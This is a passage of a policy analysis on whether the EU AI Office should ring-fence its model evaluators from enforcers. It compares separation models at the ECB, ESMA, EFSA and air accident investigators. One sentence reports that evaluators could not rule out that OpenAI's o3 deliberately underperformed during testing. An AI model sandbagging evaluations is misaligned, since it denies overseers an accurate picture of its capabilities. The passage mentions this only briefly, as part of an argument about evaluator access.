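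The single ceiling on fines matters for separation because a provider cannot lower its maximum fine by obstructing an evaluation instead of letting it reveal an infringement. The Commission must still consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets a fine, so a short delay in granting access would presumably cost far less than a dangerous model. But a company that expects evaluators to pass everything on can do little to withhold information once a formal request arrives. It can hold back mostly in the earlier, voluntary talks.

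### Signs of a barrier in the 2026 procedural regulation

The 2026 procedural regulation has no rule on how information moves between evaluations and fines. The European Commission could have included one, since it adopted the regulation under both the Act's article on evaluations and its article on fines. Four of the regulation's articles bear on the subject, and three of them suggest that evaluators' findings can be used for enforcement.

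Article 5(2) allows the Commission to use its powers over model providers before it opens proceedings for a fine. An evaluation may therefore supply the reason for opening them. Once proceedings are open, the Commission does not have to repeat the evaluation or request the same documents again. A system that separated the two stages would need a rule on which evidence from the evaluation could be used in the proceedings.

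Article 8(5) denies the provider access to internal documents but does not prevent the Commission from "disclosing and using information necessary to prove an infringement". The Commission can therefore withhold an internal evaluation report from the provider if it does not rely on the report, or disclose it and use it as evidence. Someone working on the penalty has to read the report to make that choice.

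Article 9, on confidentiality, has the wording closest to a barrier between evaluation and enforcement. The Commission may not disclose or "make accessible" business secrets that it obtained for the purposes of proceedings. But the rest of the article shows that this rule is meant to keep secrets from people outside the Commission. The Commission can ask companies to mark their secrets and supply redacted versions, and it must warn them before disclosing anything they regard as confidential. These steps would make no sense for a document passing between two Commission officials. The article also applies only to information obtained for proceedings that the Commission has opened, so information from an earlier evaluation falls under the Act's general confidentiality rule instead.

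Under Article 10(3), a Commission request for access to a model for an evaluation restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can fine a provider. A request for information, an invitation to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings also restart it. The period initially runs from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops.

If the provider in the invented case fixed its filter on 1 September 2026, the Commission would normally have until September 2031 to fine it for the earlier failure. If the Commission requested access to the model in March 2029 as part of its investigation, a new five-year period would run until March 2034. Further steps could extend the deadline again, but not beyond September 2036, not counting any time a case is before the EU's Court of Justice.

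The limitation period restarts only when the Commission takes a step for its investigation or proceedings. By listing requests for model access among these steps, the Commission classified an evaluation as a possible step towards a fine. A provider could argue that a request made purely to study systemic risk should not restart the period, because it is not part of any investigation into the provider's conduct. The list does not make this distinction, so a court would have to draw it.

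The regulation's one clear use restriction, Article 8(10), allows the provider's side to use documents obtained from the Commission's file only for the proceedings in question and related cases under the Act. The Commission, which wrote the regulation, did not place a similar restriction on itself.

### What the Act's confidentiality rule protects

Article 78, the Act's general rule on confidentiality, binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. It covers information they obtain in their work. The interests they must protect include trade secrets and source code, national security, and the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* page.

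The list also includes the effective implementation of the Act, in particular for inspections, investigations and audits. Confidentiality here serves enforcers as well as companies, since an investigation can fail if its target learns about it too early. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page, which explains the article, gives the aim as trustful cooperation between authorities. It would be odd to read such a rule as forbidding two units of one authority to cooperate.

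Under Article 78, the Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if an agreement guarantees that they will protect it. The article sets no conditions for sharing that information between units of the AI Office. It does restrict access by individual staff in one special case. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop high-risk AI themselves, only officials with the right security clearance may see the technical documentation. The legislators did not place a similar limit on access to model evaluations.

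The best legal argument for an implied restriction on how the Commission uses evaluators' findings combines two rules. A request for access to a model must state its purpose, and Article 78(2) requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. A provider could therefore claim that the Commission may use data collected to investigate a systemic risk only for that investigation, and must delete it afterwards instead of keeping it to support a fine.

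This argument has some force against careless reuse. If the Commission evaluated a model for cyber risks and found evidence of a copyright breach in the same data two years later, it would have to explain why it still had the data. But the argument is much weaker in ordinary cases, because Article 78(2) also allows authorities to request data that is strictly necessary to exercise their powers under the Act, including the power to fine. The Commission can also list both evaluation and enforcement as purposes in the same request. Unless the EU courts take a stricter view, the rule mostly gives the Commission a reason to draft its requests broadly.

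### Limits on use elsewhere in the rules

The EU has limited the use of information in two closely related cases. AI systems that are part of very large online platforms fall under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, information that an authority obtained under one of these laws may be used for supervision and enforcement under the other only if the company agrees. The text on EUR-Lex also limits the use of information that the Office collects about AI systems with its new powers to the purposes of the AI Act.

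The first of these limits separates two laws, so it could prevent the Platforms directorate from using what the AI Office learned about a chatbot. A preamble explains a law but does not bind by itself, so the protection is less certain than it looks. Neither limit separates evaluation from enforcement within the AI Act, because fining a company under the Act is one of the Act's purposes. Legislators were still writing restrictions on the use of information in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission's powers over models took effect. They may have decided against one for evaluations, or nobody may have suggested it.

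The other instance concerns the scientific panel. When the panel needs information from a provider for one of its tasks, a third of its members can authorise a request to the AI Office. If the Commission obtains the information, only the rapporteur and contributors for that task may see it, and only for a limited time. Under the European Commission's rules for the panel, the rapporteur must declare in advance that they will use it only for the stated purpose. This combines an information barrier with a use restriction, and it is the most developed example of either in the rules on general-purpose models. These limits apply to outside scientists, while the Office's own staff, who pass them the information, are under no matching restriction.

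The panel's rules also refer to the Commission's general security decisions, which protect classified information and sensitive unclassified information. Model weights or a method for making a cyberattack could easily fall into one of those categories. Security rules of this kind normally limit access to people who need the information for their work. A lawyer preparing a case against the provider would have a strong need for a test result, so the rules would be unlikely to keep it from them, though they would keep it from an official in the robotics unit.

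### How separate the Office's evaluators are

The separation of tasks is partial. The Act allows the AI Office to conduct evaluations and the Commission to impose fines, but every reference to the Office means the Commission, according to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* page. The Act therefore leaves any division of the work to the Commission. The Commission's vacancy notices combine evaluation and enforcement, except for the administration of sanctions.

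The separation of management is weak. Each unit has its own head, which gives the AI Safety unit some distance from the colleagues who administer sanctions. But the AI Safety unit's evaluators and investigators work under the same head, and both units answer to one director. No article of the Act protects evaluators from being told what to test and what to leave out.

Nothing in the Act, the 2026 procedural regulation or the rules for the scientific panel prevents evaluators' findings from being used for enforcement. Several provisions require such use, most importantly the one that makes requests for risk reduction depend on the results of an evaluation. The Commission's vacancy notices and its founding decision for the Office do not mention a barrier either.

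The Office may have a barrier between evaluators and investigators that it has not published. Without new legislation, it could restrict access to folders in its case system, limit the notes of technical compliance dialogues to a few people, or require a manager's approval before a test result is added to a penalty file. The European Commission wrote in its FAQ that the Office had established the structures it needed to use its powers, but did not describe them, and it may still have been writing some of its internal workflows in July 2026. Modest limits on who can open a sensitive file are quite likely, but a strict barrier seems unlikely because it would defeat the purpose of the mixed case teams that the Commission has been hiring for since 2024.

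An unpublished barrier might still keep a scientist from learning which result the lawyers hope for. But it would do little to make companies more open in voluntary dialogues, since a provider cannot rely on a rule it has never seen. The Commission could also abandon such a rule without telling anyone.

There is no separation of **use** within the AI Act either, and an unpublished restriction is less likely here than for the other kinds of separation. A provider would need to be able to point to the restriction when the Commission cites the evidence, so it would normally appear in a law or a public commitment. The Commission might privately give one company a written assurance about a particular set of tests, and outsiders would probably not hear of it. Without such an assurance, a company that shows the Office a dangerous result should assume that the Commission can use it in a case for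 a fine.

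## How other EU bodies separate experts from enforcers

The European Central Bank has run an information barrier between two groups of its staff since 2014, so an EU institution can build one. More often, EU bodies give experts and decision-makers separate tasks or separate managers but let findings pass between them. Air accident investigation comes closest to a use restriction. EU law forbids most uses of what witnesses tell investigators, though a court can make exceptions.

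### The European Central Bank

The ECB sets interest rates for the euro area and, since November 2014, has also supervised its largest banks. These jobs can conflict, because an official who knows that a big bank is close to failing might want lower interest rates to save it. Regulation 1024/2013, which gave the ECB its supervisory role, therefore requires it to keep the two separate. Under Article 25, staff who supervise banks must be organisationally separate from other staff and have their own reporting lines. The ECB must also adopt and publish internal rules on how the two sides exchange information.

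The ECB's decision of 17 September 2014, published on EUR-Lex (2014), takes up only six pages. A side that wants confidential information must show that it needs it for its work. The other conditions depend on the information:

- **Anonymised data from banks' regular reports:** the supervisors must hand it over on request.
- **Aggregated information:** either side may share it if it identifies no bank and is not sensitive for policy.
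- **Data on named banks, and other raw data:** the Executive Board, the ECB's top management, must approve.
- **Assessments and policy recommendations:** the Executive Board must expressly authorise their disclosure.

The side that receives the information must do its own analysis and base any decision only on that analysis. For example, a monetary policy economist who obtains a supervisor's opinion of a bank cannot simply adopt it.

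In an emergency the rule is reversed, and each side must pass on relevant confidential information without delay. This is a *gateway*, a defined exception that allows information to cross a barrier. The ECB activated the emergency provision for a limited time in 2025 because of geopolitical tensions, according to its annual report on supervision for that year. In ordinary times the barrier is less cumbersome than the decision suggests, because the Executive Board has approved a standing framework for exchanges and reviews it periodically.

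The separation is weakest at the Governing Council, which decides on interest rates and also adopts the ECB's main decisions on individual banks. A separate Supervisory Board drafts the bank decisions, and a draft counts as adopted unless the Governing Council objects within a period of at most ten working days. In 2025 the Governing Council adopted 1,154 decisions this way. It must hold separate meetings with separate agendas for its two roles, but the same people attend both. The vice-chair of the Supervisory Board always comes from the Executive Board, which also settles disputes over access to information. *The ECB's Independence and the Principle of Separation* (Nika, 2020) argued that the legal framework, and the separation principle in particular, puts the ECB's independence at risk.

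The more important limit for the AI Office is that the ECB's barrier between monetary policy and banking supervision does not separate the people who examine a bank from those who punish it. The ECB can fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover, and an inspector who finds a shortfall in the bank's accounts is on the same side of the barrier as the colleagues who prepare the fine. A special ECB unit investigates suspected breaches. Its staff have not recently supervised the bank, but they can see everything the supervisors gathered.

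### The European Securities and Markets Authority

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises credit rating agencies, trade repositories (databases of financial trades) and some other financial firms. If its supervisors find serious signs of an infringement, ESMA appoints an independent investigating officer from its own staff. Under the rule for credit rating agencies in ESMA's online rulebook, the officer must never have been involved in supervising or registering the firm. The officer can demand documents and inspect premises, and must give the firm a chance to respond before sending the findings to ESMA's Board of Supervisors. The Board then decides on any fine, and the officer takes no part in the decision.

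ESMA's *Article 64 Procedural rules for taking supervisory measures and imposing fines* has almost the same requirement for trade repositories. ESMA's record of how it handles personal data in these cases lists nine EU laws under which it appoints an officer (ESMA, 2025), so the design is well established.

ESMA's officer has access to all the documents and information the supervisors have gathered. A new person examines the firm's case, but anything the firm told its supervisors can still count against it.

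On 14 June 2024, for example, ESMA's supervisors reported serious indications of infringements by REGIS-TR, a trade repository in Luxembourg. ESMA appointed an officer three days later. The officer sent the company initial findings in April 2025 and amended them after the company replied. In October the Board agreed with most of the officer's findings, and on 17 February 2026 it fined the company €1,374,000.

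ESMA's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors* (2026) repeatedly cites the supervisors' report and its exhibits in its footnotes. One part of the case concerned a shared folder of confidential data that British repositories should have lost access to after Brexit. The company's checklists had not covered this, and ESMA proved it with documents its supervisors had obtained. The separation of tasks still mattered, because the findings changed twice as new people examined them. It also helped make the procedure slow. The case took 20 months from the supervisors' report to the fine, long enough for an AI company to replace the model in question several times.

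ESMA's *Sanctions and Enforcement* lists about 20 cases from 2014 to 2026, with only one a year since 2022. The design might have to change if the number of cases rose sharply. The Commission has proposed making ESMA the EU's central financial supervisor, with a new Executive Board of full-time members to take supervisory decisions, according to *European Commission introduces Market Integration and Supervision Package*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

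### Experts in another department or agency

A regulator can also place its experts in a different organisation. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in 2023, belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science department. Its data scientists and social scientists study the algorithms of very large online platforms, and DG CONNECT uses their work to enforce the Digital Services Act. The expert who examines a recommendation algorithm therefore works under a different head of department from the lawyer who prepares the case, although both work for the Commission.

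The centre's scientists and the enforcers have separate managers, but information between them is not restricted, since the centre exists to supply the enforcers with technical findings. An enforcement manager cannot decide a scientist's promotion, but can presumably influence which questions the scientist works on. The Commission created the centre without a founding regulation like the ECB's or ESMA's, and could reorganise it just as easily.

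The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in Parma is further from the decision-makers. The EU created it in 2002, after the BSE crisis ("mad cow disease") damaged trust in official food advice. Regulation 178/2002 gives it legal personality, its own director and its own budget. EFSA's scientists assess the risk of a food additive or a pesticide, and the Commission and the member states decide what to do about it. They must take into account EFSA's results, other legitimate factors and the precautionary principle.

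EFSA has to publish its opinions, so its findings reach the public as well as the decision-makers. A company cannot keep EFSA's conclusions about foreseeable health effects secret by claiming confidentiality. In May 2021 EFSA concluded that it could no longer consider titanium dioxide, a white colouring, safe as a food additive. The Commission banned that use in January 2022.

EFSA's independence protects its scientific work from political pressure but does little to reassure companies worried about what the scientists will find. Companies submit their studies anyway because they cannot sell a new additive or pesticide in the EU without authorisation. AI models need no such authorisation. If the EU moved the AI Office's evaluators to an agency like EFSA, the agency would depend on what companies volunteered unless it had powers to demand information.

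### Air accident investigation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) separates safety investigations into why an airliner crashed from any police or court inquiry into who was to blame. Every member state must have a permanent safety investigation authority whose only aim is to prevent accidents, "without apportioning blame or liability". It must be independent of the authorities that certify aircraft, license crews and run air traffic control, and it may not take instructions from anyone.

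Aviation regulators still receive a lot of information from the investigation. The EU's aviation safety agency and the national authorities can send advisers, who may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, receive copies of relevant documents and take part in tests. But the advisers may not join the read-out of cockpit voice or image recorders, or attend meetings on the causes of the accident or on safety recommendations. The legislators, like the ECB, were especially careful with experts' conclusions that were still being formed.

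Article 14 of the regulation protects witnesses' statements to the investigators, the investigators' notes and draft reports, and cockpit recordings, among other records. Nobody may disclose these records or use them for anything except a safety investigation, unless a court or another competent authority finds that the benefits of doing so outweigh the harm to this and future investigations. In Britain, *The Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents and Incidents) Regulations 2018* treat a knowing breach of the rule by an inspector, an official or anyone who has received such records from them as a contravention similar to an offence. Information in the final report is exempt.

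A British court weighed these interests in 2016, when the UK was still in the EU. A vintage jet had crashed at the Shoreham air show in southern England in August 2015, killing 11 people, and the police asked for material held by the accident investigators. The High Court released film from cameras in the cockpit but refused to release the pilot's statements to the investigators or the results of tests done for the investigation. This made the police's case harder to build, but they could still question the pilot themselves and commission their own tests.

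The published conclusions have much less protection. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the English Court of Appeal allowed a family suing over a fatal crash to use the investigators' final report as evidence. An airline may therefore know that its staff can speak fairly freely to investigators, but that the resulting report may be read out in court.

The investigators can recommend urgent safety action at any stage, even before they finish their report. The authority or company that receives the recommendation must reply within 90 days. If the investigators suspect sabotage or another unlawful act, they must inform the competent authorities immediately.

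### The five bodies compared

The table applies the four kinds of separation to the five bodies and, for comparison, the AI Office.

| Body | Tasks | Management | Information | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | Separate staff for monetary policy and bank supervision | Separate reporting lines, with shared leadership at the top | Barrier with an approval procedure and an emergency gateway | No ban on use for fines against banks |
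| ESMA | Supervisors, investigating officer and Board have separate roles | The officer is independent of the Board but works inside ESMA | The officer sees all supervisory documents | No restriction on using supervisors' findings |
| European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency | Experts analyse, DG CONNECT enforces | Separate departments of the Commission | Findings go to enforcers | No known restriction |
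| European Food Safety Authority | Scientists assess risks, the Commission and member states decide | Separate legal body | Opinions are public | Decision-makers must consider the findings |
| Air accident investigation | Safety inquiry is separate from blame | Independent national authority | Regulators receive facts but miss talks on causes | Statements, notes and recordings protected, final report much less so |
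| AI Office | Partly separate | Two unit heads, one director | No published barrier | No restriction within the AI Act |

Only the ECB has a full set of rules for passing information between two parts of one institution, and only accident investigators have strong limits on how their information can be used. Both allow exceptions, but the experts don't decide alone when these apply. The Executive Board rules on disputed requests at the ECB, and a court or another authority rules on protected accident records. The other three bodies separate the people but let the experts' findings reach the enforcers.

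None of the five has exactly the same problem as the AI Office. The rules of the ECB, ESMA and EFSA would not reassure a company that fears a fine for what it shows evaluators. The rules on accident investigation would offer some reassurance, mostly about what people say and about working papers.

### What the Commission could do by itself

The Commission could separate tasks and management without new legislation, because the Act lets it decide how to divide the work. It could split the AI Safety unit into evaluators and investigators, or move the evaluators to the Joint Research Centre. It could also adopt a one-paragraph rule, copied from ESMA's, barring anyone who had discussed compliance with a provider or evaluated its model from leading a penalty case against that provider.

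The Commission could also adopt an information barrier by internal decision, and the ECB's six-page decision would be a reasonable starting point. Under the current Act, the barrier would need an exception for information about serious dangers, so that the Commission could still request measures to reduce risk. The barrier would also not cover the commissioners, who decide collectively and would have to know the main evidence before fining anyone. Their position would be similar to that of the ECB's Governing Council.

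The barrier could also keep evidence in the company's favour from the enforcers. EU law requires the Commission to examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially before it decides a case. If the evaluators found that a provider's safety filter worked well, but the barrier kept this from the lawyers preparing a fine for a weak filter, the provider could ask a court to annul the decision. The Commission could let only favourable results through, but when none arrived, the lawyers would learn that the evaluators had found nothing favourable. ESMA avoids the problem by giving its officer all the evidence.

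Use restrictions are harder for the Commission to create alone, but it has done something similar in competition law. Under its 2006 leniency notice, companies can receive immunity from fines, or lower fines, for revealing a cartel. A company that turns out not to qualify for immunity can withdraw its evidence, but the Commission may still use its normal powers to obtain the same information. In a similar notice for AI companies, the Commission could promise not to cite what they volunteer in technical compliance dialogues. The EU courts generally expect the Commission to follow its own published rules of practice or give good reasons for departing from them, so the promise would have some legal weight. It would not bind national authorities or courts, and a later Commission could withdraw it for future cases.

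The Commission might be able to create a firmer separation by amending the 2026 procedural regulation to restrict how it uses evaluation results, after a vote by a committee of member-state representatives. Article 92 of the Act requires the Commission to set the detailed arrangements and conditions for evaluations in an implementing act, according to the copy published by SpringLex (2024). It is uncertain whether the restriction would be lawful, because an implementing act may fill in the details of a law but may not change it, and a rule against using evaluation results as evidence for fines could count as a change. The restriction would also cover only formal evaluations, not the voluntary talks.

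The European Commission could make outside evaluators more independent of the enforcers by amending the same regulation, for example to bar an expert who had advised on a penalty case against a company from evaluating that company's models. The Commission checks whether an expert is independent of AI companies by looking at shared ownership or staff and at contracts over at least the previous 12 months, but the regulation has no test of independence from the people preparing a fine. The Commission may draw up a standing list of experts or appoint members of the scientific panel directly, and a provider can object to the choice.

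### What would need a change in the AI Act

The European Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act to create a barrier that the Commission could not remove by itself. The main legal difference from the ECB is that Article 25 of the ECB's supervisory regulation already requires it to have and publish rules on information exchange, although the ECB wrote those rules itself. A similar article in the AI Act could be short and leave the details to the Commission.

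A complete barrier with no gateway would also require an amendment, as would a use restriction that binds national authorities as well as the Commission. The use restriction would fit best in Article 78, on confidentiality, and Article 101, on fines. Legislators could model its wording on the accident rules, protecting companies' voluntary statements and evaluators' notes while leaving formal evaluation reports available as evidence.

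A separate agency with its own evaluation powers would require the most legislation. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) compares three designs for enforcing the EU's AI rules. The work could be done within the Commission, by an agency at arm's length, or by a Commission department together with one or more agencies. The paper favours the combination as the most likely to keep working through disruption. Its comparison is about the general balance between control and independence, so it only indirectly supports a separate testing agency. Such an agency would probably take years to set up and would compete with the AI Office for the same few specialists.

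### What about 40 evaluators could staff

If 30 of the AI Safety unit's roughly 40 staff can evaluate models and they divide their time evenly among the Commission's five examples of systemic risk, each risk has six people. If the Commission moved half of them to a separate enforcement team, each team would have three people per risk, and one resignation could leave a team without its only specialist in, say, the theft of model weights. The recruits planned for 2027 may help only partly, because many of them will probably supervise AI products.

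The ECB separated supervision from monetary policy with far more staff than the AI Office has, and created four directorates-general for supervision alone. A small office could still benefit from one rule in the ECB's 2014 decision, which lets the two functions share support services. Several of these services have divisions that work only on supervision. The AI Office could similarly let evaluators and investigators share secure computers and testing software, provided that it controlled who could open the results.

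ESMA's design would be much cheaper. If the Commission opened one or two penalty cases a year, it would need only a few people who had not worked on the company before. They could come from Regulation and Compliance or from outside the Office, but they would have to understand the tests well enough to question them. Some could learn this from the evaluators, since ESMA's design lets the investigator see everything. The main drawback would be delay, because a new investigator has to learn the case.

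Air accident authorities show that an independent body can be small. EU law requires each authority to have at least one available investigator who can lead an inquiry into a major accident. Authorities can ask each other for help, which should be free as far as possible. An independent evaluation team could borrow people from the scientific panel or the Commission's list of experts, although the best candidates may have recent contracts with the companies the team tests.

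A use restriction would need hardly any extra staff if it only barred the Commission from citing certain material. If it also barred investigators from following up leads from that material, the Office would need a second team that had never seen it, and would again have to divide about 30 specialists in two. With its present staff, the Office could probably manage ESMA's rule on new investigators and a narrow promise about what companies say in voluntary talks. A full information barrier between evaluators and investigators would be very hard to staff before the 2027 recruits arrive.

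## Arguments for and against a ring-fenced evaluation function

A ring-fenced evaluation function is a team or body of evaluators with its own staff and management, and with rules on what it may pass to enforcers. The main recent plans for reforming EU digital enforcement don't include one for AI models. Most would reorganise enforcement as a whole, and the most detailed would keep testing and fines together in a new agency. The case for ring-fencing therefore rests on more general arguments that companies would be more open, the science would be better, foreign institutes would share more, and companies would get a fairer hearing. These arguments support different designs, and only the openness argument requires a limit on what enforcers may do with findings. The most serious practical objection is that few people can test advanced models.

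### Proposals for reorganising enforcement

*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) is the most detailed recent plan. It proposes turning HaDEA, an agency that runs EU health and digital programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency with power over AI models, large online platforms and dominant "gatekeeper" companies. Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who called for more safety and compliance staff at the AI Office, and Koomen is an independent analyst (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*).

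Under the plan, the Commission would still decide which models fall under the rules on systemic risk, and the agency would handle investigations, audits, inspections and fines. This would separate policy from enforcement but keep model evaluators and enforcers together. It might bring them closer, because the agency could absorb the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, whose scientists now work in a different Commission department from the enforcers.

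Zenner and Koomen worry mainly about political interference, because the Commission enforces digital law while negotiating with other countries over trade and security. They write that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally delayed a Google fine in early 2026, which more than 30 civil society groups called a capitulation to US pressure. An agency outside the Commission would shield both evaluators and other enforcement staff from such pressure.

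Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, made a similar case in *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025). In a March 2026 policy brief, its recommendation was narrower. It favoured an independent agency of 200 to 250 people for the Digital Services Act, but found no strong case yet for one to enforce the AI Act. It argued that the rules on AI were still changing too quickly and that the Commission would lose experts it needed. The first reason has since become somewhat weaker, because the amendments that the brief gave as an example became law in July 2026.

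CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) comes closer to ring-fencing, at least in its wording. CERRE, a think tank whose members include several large technology companies, called for separate Commission teams for legislation, enforcement, evaluation and industrial strategy. But "evaluation" in EU policy papers often means checking whether a law has worked, so this recommendation may be unrelated to testing AI models.

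In 2019, a German government commission proposed a similar separation for digital markets. Its Digital Markets Transformation Agency would have gathered and analysed information without any enforcement powers. Zenner and Koomen consider this insufficient because they think the EU has enough information but lacks the ability to act on it.

Other critics object to the AI Office's broader mix of tasks. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, questioned whether innovation, safety and regulation belong in one organisation. They wrote for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, while the Office still had no head of AI safety. They suggested that if the Office could not hire outside scientists, it might have to concentrate on regulation and leave the promotion of AI to a new research institution. Evaluation would presumably then stay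 with the regulator.

The closest American proposal to a ring-fenced evaluation function concerns a standards body that does not exist yet. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a body that would test advanced models up to 30 days before release. He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy on the Council on Foreign Relations website, recommended separating three functions of such a body from the start: writing safety specifications, building testing infrastructure and evaluating models. AI companies could pay for the infrastructure but not the specifications, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations.

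This separation would limit the industry's influence over the tests. The article recommends sorting the findings into public ratings, confidential results for the company, and classified details of what a model can do. It does not discuss whether a regulator could use the findings to punish a company.

None of these plans would separate the AI Safety unit's evaluators from its investigators or from the Regulation and Compliance unit. The AI Act requires two reviews in which the idea could be raised. The Commission must assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs a separate agency to fix problems with enforcement.

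### Whether companies would tell evaluators more

The argument that ring-fencing would make companies more open has four premises:

1. A provider's staff know things about a model that the AI Office would not discover by testing it.
2. The Office will learn some of these things only if the provider volunteers them.
3. Providers keep quiet largely because they fear a fine.
4. A ring-fence would remove that fear.

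There is good evidence that outside testers miss things. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to the draft of the 2026 procedural regulation, gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it lacked information it needed to interpret the results and could not rule out that the model had underperformed on purpose. The Commission can now demand much deeper access, including to a model's weights. But the weights do not show which safeguards the company's engineers tried and abandoned, or which of their own test results they distrusted.

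It is less clear how much of this the Commission could learn only from volunteers. It can ask broad questions in a formal request, and the Associated Press reported that it reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. Employees can also use its whistleblower tool. The knowledge it still couldn't get is mostly informal, such as an engineer's unrecorded doubt that no investigator would think to ask about. The Office probably depends more on goodwill before a model's release, because the Act generally exempts testing at that stage.

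The premise about fear of fines is the weakest. Companies also worry about competitors, thieves and lawsuits, and a barrier between two groups of EU officials would do little to ease those concerns. The technology industry could have asked for such a barrier in April 2026, when the Commission consulted on the draft regulation. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the response of a trade association for computer and internet companies, asks for tighter limits on who may read the case file, better security for sensitive information, more time to answer accusations and a narrower power to demand access. It does not ask the Commission to keep evaluation results out of penalty cases.

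This is only modest evidence, since a trade association may ask for what it expects to get, and publicly asking to hide dangerous findings from enforcers would have looked bad. But it suggests that leaks worry the industry a great deal, perhaps as much as fines do.

A ring-fence would remove the fear only if companies trusted it, and they probably would not trust an internal rule that the Commission could change next year.

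If nothing a company told evaluators could be used against it, a cynical company could also shield itself from fines by disclosing every weakness it knew of. Supporters of a ring-fence can reply that the protection need cover only the company's statements, so the Commission could still test the model, find the weakness itself and fine the company on that evidence. This narrower protection answers the objection, but it gives the company less reason to disclose weaknesses, because a disclosure may show the Commission where to look.

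The argument is somewhat persuasive for voluntary talks but very weak for formal evaluations, where the provider must cooperate anyway. It supports limiting how the Commission uses voluntary statements, but it does not require the Commission to move evaluators to another unit.

### Whether the findings would be better science

Evaluating advanced models is an immature science. Benchmarks stop being useful once models reach the top scores, results often lack a stated uncertainty, and a test of one version of a model may not hold for the next, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Evaluators therefore have to make many choices, including how many attempts to allow, how hard to try to break a safeguard and when to stop.

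Supporters of ring-fencing argue that evaluators would make better decisions about testing if their managers had no stake in the case. An official preparing a penalty wants one legal question answered by a deadline, and evidence that a safeguard failed is more useful to that official than evidence that it worked. An evaluator who works closely with the official may, in good faith, stop testing as soon as the safeguard fails.

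Pressure can also come from the other direction. If the Commission's leaders want to avoid a quarrel with Washington, an inconclusive test would suit them. Bruegel's brief uses game theory to explain why independence helps. A foreign government gains from threatening tariffs only if whoever it threatens can give way. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened Britain over the regulator Ofcom's investigation into X, but the British government does not control Ofcom's investigations, so the threat could achieve little. The brief discusses enforcement, but the same reasoning would apply to evaluations if the evaluators chose their own tests and published the results.

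However, penalty cases can improve the science, because a company that faces a large fine will pay experts to look for every flaw in the Commission's method. Most research receives less scrutiny than that. Evaluators who never work on a case might also drift towards questions that interest researchers but don't help a regulator. Bruegel's brief describes a related problem with independent agencies, which can lose influence on new laws because they no longer work alongside the people who draft them.

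Supporters of a ring-fence can answer that scrutiny in a case comes only after the evaluators have chosen their method, and that most evaluations will probably never lead to a case. They are right about the timing, but the Commission could address this without a ring-fence. Its evaluators could write down the method, the number of attempts and the definition of failure before they start, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. They could also publish a summary afterwards, leaving out trade secrets, as Uuk recommended, though the final regulation's articles on evaluations do not require this.

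These steps would reduce bias even if the evaluators and investigators shared an office. The scientific argument is a good reason to let evaluators control their methods and to protect them from pressure by managers, but not to stop enforcers from reading the results.

### Whether foreign institutes would share more

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared Britain's AI Security Institute with the AI Office in March 2025. Both bodies develop tests, watch for new risks and take part in the international network of AI safety institutes, but only the AI Office helps to apply a law and investigates infringements. By then the institute had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had done no technical evaluations. The AI Office has since appointed a safety head and gained its enforcement powers, so the difference in experience may be smaller now.

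The argument for ring-fencing is that the institute would share more with a European evaluator that could promise to keep the information from enforcers. Companies show the institute unreleased models, supposedly in part because it is not a regulator. They might stop cooperating if it passed what it learned to a regulator in Brussels.

Thurnherr and colleagues give this some support. They advise the institute and the AI Office to keep in mind that the institute handles companies' proprietary information and that the AI Office is a regulator. They also suggest that the two work separately on tests that need very sensitive information or deep access to a model. Nguyen and colleagues add that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Such an agreement could bar the tester from sharing the results, and a company that felt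 betrayed could refuse access to its next model.

But most of the reasons *Looking Ahead* gives for caution would also apply to a ring-fenced evaluator. Secrets are harder to protect when more people know them, whether or not those people can issue fines. The brief also contains no evidence that companies tell the institute more because it has no enforcement powers. They may cooperate because its testers are good or because it can draw on the knowledge of Britain's security agencies.

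Even without a barrier inside the AI Office, the two bodies can already share a great deal that isn't secret. For example, the brief recommends that they exchange testing tools, agree on consistent ways to measure and report results, and fund researchers to spend time in both offices. It suggests that they could even test models together after release.

The AI Office also has no legal personality, so the Commission would have to sign any confidentiality agreement, and the British would have to trust the whole Commission to respect the barrier. An agency with its own legal personality could sign for itself and would be a more convincing partner, so this argument favours an agency over a new unit.

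The Commission might also get the same information from a future international body. According to Uuk's newsletter of October 2026, the EU has backed a proposal for a body to monitor AI safety, which Finland and Norway led and 20 other countries signed. If governments let the body collect test results, the Commission could learn some of what the national institutes know without reorganising the AI Office.

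### Whether providers would get a fairer hearing

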